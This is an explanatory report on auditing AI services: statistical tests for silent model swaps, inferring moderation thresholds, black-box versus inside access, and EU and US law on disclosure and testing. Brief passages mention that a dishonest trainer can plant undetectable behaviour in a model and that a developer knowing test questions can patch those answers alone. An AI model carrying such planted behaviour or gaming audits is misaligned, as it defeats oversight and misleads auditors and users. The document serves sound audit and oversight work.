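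To check whether this was chance, Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model never repeated the page "Abortion" as asked, and it always repeated an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular test. A single answer is therefore weak evidence for a page like this one. The researchers concluded that refusals had probably increased, but they had not collected 100 answers per page before the change for comparison.

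They noted that Texas was passing a law about abortion pills that week. They had no evidence that the law influenced OpenAI, and called the connection speculative.

### Testing which model is running

Other researchers have developed statistical tests for whether a service is still running the same language model. These tests compare the replies themselves, so they can detect a change that doesn't affect accuracy.

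*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a set of replies from the service with a set from a reference, which can be an official copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. It pairs up replies and counts the positions where the text matches. If replies from the same set match each other more than replies from different sets do, the two models probably differ.

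Two sets of replies will always differ somewhat by chance. To judge whether the gap between them is too large to be chance, a tester can mix the replies, split them at random into two new sets, and measure the gap again, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a gap as large as the real one, the tester reports a change. When nothing has changed, this method gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

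Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released models. False alarms would explain only one or two of the 11.

Later tests are much cheaper. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and some services report the probability of each possible token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary a little between requests, so the test compares averages. It could detect changes as small as one step of extra training. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, supplied the probabilities.

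In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement. They look for inputs on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two tokens. With the randomness setting turned down, the model still switches between the two. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then always begins with the same token.

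Researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider, Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model. Customers who specified that exact version would have received answers from its replacement.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test companies that resell access to other companies' models. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. If the genuine model picks blue 60% of the time, it should pick blue about 30 times in 50 answers, give or take three or four. If the reseller's model picks blue only 15 times, it is probably a different model or running differently.

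The four methods need different numbers of replies:

| Method | Replies per check | Stored replies for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 250 | typically detected 77% of changes, with 5% false alarms |
| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | 10 | 10 | AUC of 0.92 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, near-ties | 15 | 250 | AUC of 0.90 |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | 5,000 | over 99.5% correct decisions for four models |

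An AUC of 0.92 means a changed model produces a larger difference than an unchanged one 92% of the time. The results in the table aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tested different kinds of change. Gao and colleagues' method had an AUC of only 0.67 on the very small changes that Chauvin and colleagues used in 2025.

The 99.5% figure is also a poor measure of false alarms. For each model, Miao and colleagues averaged the results of 15 comparisons with a substitute and only one with the genuine model. A false-alarm rate of 5% in that one comparison would lower the average by only about 0.3 percentage points, but a customer who ran the test daily would get about 18 false alarms a year. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues reduced false alarms by counting a change only if it lasted at least four days.

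All four studies tested models that generate text, not moderation classifiers. A moderation system that returns scores should suit this kind of monitoring, since each response contains several numbers. A system that returns only a flag provides much less information per query.

### What a fixed test set can miss

A fixed test set can give strong evidence that an update changed something, but much weaker evidence that it changed nothing. By the rule of three, if 300 random posts all get the same answers as before, the update could still have changed the answers to about 1% of posts. The test set will also miss any new branch that its posts and accounts never trigger.

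The same limit applies to the statistical tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, used Gao and colleagues' test and warned that passing it doesn't certify that a service is running the right model. The test covers only the samples the researchers evaluated.

Test sets also become outdated. A collection from 2020 contains no slurs coined since, so the provider could change how the system handles newer slurs without affecting the test results. A tester can add new posts each year but should keep the old ones too, because detecting a change between two dates requires sending the same inputs on both.

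When a test detects a change, the cause may remain unclear. Miao and colleagues found that different settings or hidden instructions could make a genuine model fail their test, so they could not tell from the replies whether a reseller had swapped the model or changed how it ran. Likewise, a moderation system that flags fewer posts might have a new model, a higher threshold or a more lenient policy. Visible scores can help distinguish a new threshold from a new model, but they don't show why the provider made the change.

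### What to record with a threshold

An inferred threshold describes one system under particular conditions, and is of little use unless those conditions are recorded with it. A useful record might look like this invented example: "On 3 March 2026, version 4's threshold for flagging English comments as harassment was above 0.50 and no higher than 0.60. We used new, free accounts registered in Germany."

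Each threshold estimate should be recorded with both the test date and the version name. A provider can change the system's behaviour without changing the version name, so the name alone may not identify what was tested. The date alone may not either, because a provider may run two versions at once or move customers to a new one at different times. If the provider supplies only a "latest" name, the record should include that fact.

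Account type can affect the result as much as an update can. Meta's documents described very different limits for small advertisers and big spenders. WeChat also applies different rules to accounts registered in mainland China. A tester who used a small advertiser's account one year and a big spender's the next could easily mistake the difference between the accounts for a change in the rule.

Testers should also keep the inputs and the raw answers, so that someone else can repeat the test and compare the results post by post. An estimated threshold range, such as 0.50 to 0.60, isn't enough, because a new model could have the same threshold and still flag different posts.

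Facchini argues that providers should attach a version record to every response, and that auditors should repeat their tests when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, but no provider in Facchini's study promised a year's notice of changes.

Broad findings may last longer than exact figures. In all 16 of Facchini's main test runs, the models favoured founders from elite universities, though the size of the preference varied between models and over time. Similarly, a moderation system might still be stricter with new accounts after an update changes the measured threshold, but a tester would have to repeat the test to know.

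## What documents and inside access can show

Sending the same posts a year apart can show that a moderation system has changed, but not whether the provider raised a threshold or trained a new model. The provider's records could show which happened. Outsiders rarely see those records, but they can get some of the same information from documentation, notices to users, published code, and data that the law requires companies to share.

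### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | Can it reveal a threshold? | Can it reveal a branch that no test has triggered? | Can it reveal past changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside queries | sometimes, as a range | no | only between repeated tests |
| Provider's documentation | if the provider includes it | if the provider describes it | if the provider keeps a public log |
| Notices to users | rarely | if it has affected another user | only indirectly |
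| Published code | if the settings are included | yes | if earlier versions are included |
| Records of scores and decisions | as a narrow range | if it has run on someone else's content | if the records are dated |
| Confidential inspection | yes | yes | if the provider kept a history |

Documentation is the easiest of these sources to get, but the provider chooses what goes into it. OpenAI explains how its moderation endpoint combines 13 categories but doesn't give the cut-offs. Of the five commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited, three gave no date for their model and four didn't disclose its type. Still, documentation can describe steps that no test would reveal, such as the human review OpenAI conducts before referring a case to the police.

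Published code can reveal a branch that has never run, such as an extra check on accounts less than a day old. But programmers often keep thresholds in a separate settings file, which the provider can leave unpublished or change without touching the code. Readers also need the trained classifier to work out what score a comment would get. Some guard models are openly available, but a company that uses one can still keep its own threshold secret.

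A million records of scores and decisions could narrow a single threshold to a tiny range. Such records also show how a threshold affects ordinary users, which is why the researchers who measured the burden of login checks used a telecoms company's own data.

An inspector with access to the live system's code, settings and history could find all three. But some of the rule may exist only in the judgement of human reviewers, and in some models a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour that cannot be detected even from a full description of the model.

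### Whether queries are enough for an audit

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Their main reason is that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, auditors can't be certain from any finite number of queries how the system will behave on inputs they haven't tested.

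An auditor who can only send messages to a system also can't test its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying problem. When auditors do find a fault, they may not know its cause, which makes it harder to correct.

The researchers recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's internal numbers and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including code, documentation, training data and internal test results. Outside-the-box access is probably more useful for finding a trigger threshold, because a threshold is usually a setting applied to the model's score and may not appear in the model itself.

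Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The auditor chooses the queries, whereas a provider can choose which documents to hand over. The results are also evidence about the system itself, not just about what the provider wrote down. An auditor can test hypothetical cases and repeat the same test after the provider replaces the model. Black-box access also costs less than a full inspection and doesn't expose trade secrets.

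The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. But they think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to the details of each one. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful. They want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers don't mistake a limited test for a thorough one.

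The best evidence about hidden thresholds would combine inside access with queries to the live service. Suppose a settings file lists the violence threshold as 0.55, and internal records show that a test post scored 0.60. If the live service doesn't flag the post, the file can't fully explain the result. The service may be using different settings, or another branch may have exempted the post. An inspector without the query, or an outside tester without the file and records, would have missed the conflict.

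### What the EU requires

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service (one that stores content for its users) must explain its decision when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its rules. It must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision, but it doesn't have to give a score or a threshold.

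A user might learn, for example, that software removed a comment under the rule on threats. This is more than many testers can find out, but the user still wouldn't know whether the comment scored 0.61 or 0.99. The duty doesn't cover bulk commercial spam or flags that lead to no restriction.

The DSA places further duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including assessing risks, commissioning independent audits, giving researchers access to data and explaining algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

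The Commission had designated 28 such services by 31 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). The three newest have until the end of December to comply, as The Brussels Times reported in *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026). The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. That classification alone does not bring it under the duty to give reasons, which applies to hosting services. The designation also does not cover the moderation endpoint that OpenAI offers to developers.

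The audits take place at least once a year. Under the audit rules reproduced by Eurlexa, the provider hires the auditor and must help it get the relevant information. The same rules, as published by Lexaris, require the auditor to have a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that it has missed no errors or omissions. An auditor could therefore see a threshold that the public can't, but it doesn't have to check every branch.

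*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) gives some evidence against the concern that an auditor chosen by the company might be too lenient. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons for not checking ages across the whole site and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. After such a finding, the DSA gives the company a month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to set out what it will do and justify any recommendation it refuses to follow (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

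The DSA doesn't require companies to publish their thresholds, and companies can remove confidential information from the public versions of audit reports. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-known case of a DSA disclosure that gives the numerical threshold of a moderation classifier. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies have not yet published all of this year's reports and the existing ones are long. Scott and Jahangir helped build a searchable library of the reports, but it finds only exact words, so a search for "threshold" would miss a report that used "confidence level" instead.

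The numbers companies publish are mostly totals. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this covered all the AI-generated videos on the site. Without knowing how many there were in total, nobody can tell how many TikTok missed, let alone where it set its threshold. The DSA also requires services to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate, which are more useful but don't identify a threshold either.

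Researchers vetted by a national regulator may be able to get more. Since October 2025, they have been able to request non-public data from very large services to study risks to society. The data could in principle include moderation scores. But the DSA never defines "data", as Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier*, and companies tend to read it as anonymous totals in datasets they have already designed. On that reading, researchers could get the number of posts removed each month but not the score of each post. Companies can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

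Enforcement against X has been slow. In July 2026 the Commission accepted the company's plan for transparency and researchers' access to data and gave it six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026), so the deadline is in January 2027. A legal right to data is still more secure than a company's voluntary offer. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026).

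### Testing and the law in the United States

In the United States, researchers have worried that testing a website could be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If breaking a site's terms of service counted as either, anyone who broke them by opening a test account under an invented name could face prosecution.

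Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, challenged the law. They wanted to test whether hiring sites ranked candidates differently by race, gender or age. They planned to post fictitious job seekers and jobs, each labeled as not real, and compare the rankings. This would break the sites' rules against false information.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that the plaintiffs' research plans were not criminal, because breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The court reasoned that such terms are long, change often and get little attention from users, so they don't give fair warning of a criminal penalty. It also worried about making each website "its own criminal jurisdiction".

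Because the court found no crime, it dismissed the case without deciding whether the constitutional right to free speech protects this kind of research. It said that breaking the terms might still have consequences under civil law. It also left open what happens when a company sends a researcher a letter ordering them to stop. A researcher who receives one may be in more legal danger than one who has only broken the terms.

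According to the researchers' lawyers in ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, the researchers appealed even though they had won, because the ruling was one judge's opinion and no order prevented a prosecution. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court then ruled that the Act doesn't cover people who misuse access they are entitled to. The ACLU of DC took this as confirming its victory and dropped the appeal. *Van Buren* makes prosecution for violating terms of service much less likely, but the Court expressly left open whether contracts or policies, as well as technical barriers, can limit access under the Act.

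### What the contracts prohibit

A tester can break a contract without committing a crime. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, prohibit attempts to reverse engineer its services or discover their "underlying components", including algorithms. They also prohibit extracting data or output automatically.

OpenAI has a separate agreement for businesses and developers. The May 2025 version defines reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover underlying components. Mistral, a French AI company, has a similar rule, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI EU Terms of Use*.

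It is unclear how far these bans apply to testing a moderation system. Copying a classifier through repeated queries would almost certainly break OpenAI's business terms. Searching for a hidden cut-off might too, since a cut-off is arguably a component of the algorithm. But the terms also make customers responsible for checking that the output is accurate and suitable for their purposes. A customer who sends 1,000 labelled comments to the moderation endpoint and counts the errors seems to be doing that, even though the results may also narrow down the cut-off.

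OpenAI can suspend a customer that breaks its terms. The business agreement normally prevents either side from claiming indirect losses, such as lost profits, except when a customer breaks these restrictions. Both sets of terms allow reverse engineering where the law forbids banning it, so a tester's position may vary by country. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists separate policies on research access and on reporting security flaws in good faith, which may give some researchers a safer route.

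### Should providers publish their thresholds?

The main argument for secrecy is that people who know a limit can stay just below it. This is most convincing when the limit is on something anyone can count. If a site bans accounts after three violations in a month, a spammer who knows the rule can stop at two. A published blocklist would be just as easy to work around.

Knowing the threshold is less useful to a harasser who can't see what score a comment will get. If the provider shows scores and flags to anyone who asks, users can already narrow down the threshold themselves, so publishing it reveals little more. Publishing the threshold is riskiest when the provider has kept it secret but lets people see the scores.

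Secrecy also disadvantages people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a site removes a harmless joke that scored 0.56. If the user knew both the score and the threshold, they could argue that the decision was close and ask for human review. A persistent spammer with hundreds of accounts may be able to find the threshold by trial and error, but an ordinary user with one account can't. Secrecy may still be worthwhile if it makes each attempt difficult enough.

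The case for openness is stronger for business customers. A children's game and a crime news site need different settings, and their operators can't choose well without knowing what the default does. Hartmann and colleagues recommended better guidance on thresholds for this reason. A provider could give its customers this information without revealing each site's chosen limit to that site's users.

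Published error rates are a possible compromise. Suppose a provider reports that its system misses 30% of violations and flags 2% of harmless comments. On a site where 1% of comments are violations, a million comments would produce 7,000 correct flags and 19,800 false alarms:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless comments | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |

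About 74% of the flagged comments would be harmless. Even without knowing the threshold, users and regulators could use this figure to argue that the site shouldn't remove comments automatically. The figures would need to come with a description of the test comments.

A provider could also publish a dated notice with each new version, such as this invented example: "Version 5 replaced the harassment model on 3 March. On our fixed test set, the share of comments flagged rose from 4.0% to 4.6%." This would tell researchers when to repeat their tests, and customers when to check their settings, without revealing the new threshold. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires it to notify business customers only of updates that materially reduce what the service can do, and a changed threshold might not qualify.

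Confidential access would let an auditor check the threshold itself. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. An auditor could run tests on the provider's servers without being able to copy the model, or develop tests on a mock version for the provider to run on the real one. For full access, auditors could work at the provider's offices under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. The researchers argue that such safeguards could make auditors no more of a leak risk than the provider's own employees, who may leave for a competitor.

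The auditor could then publicly answer a specific question while keeping the threshold secret. For example, the auditor might confirm that large and small advertisers face the same limit on past violations, or that a threshold has not changed since the last audit. The public would have to trust the auditor, but outside testers could still check whether the system's visible behaviour fits the auditor's account.
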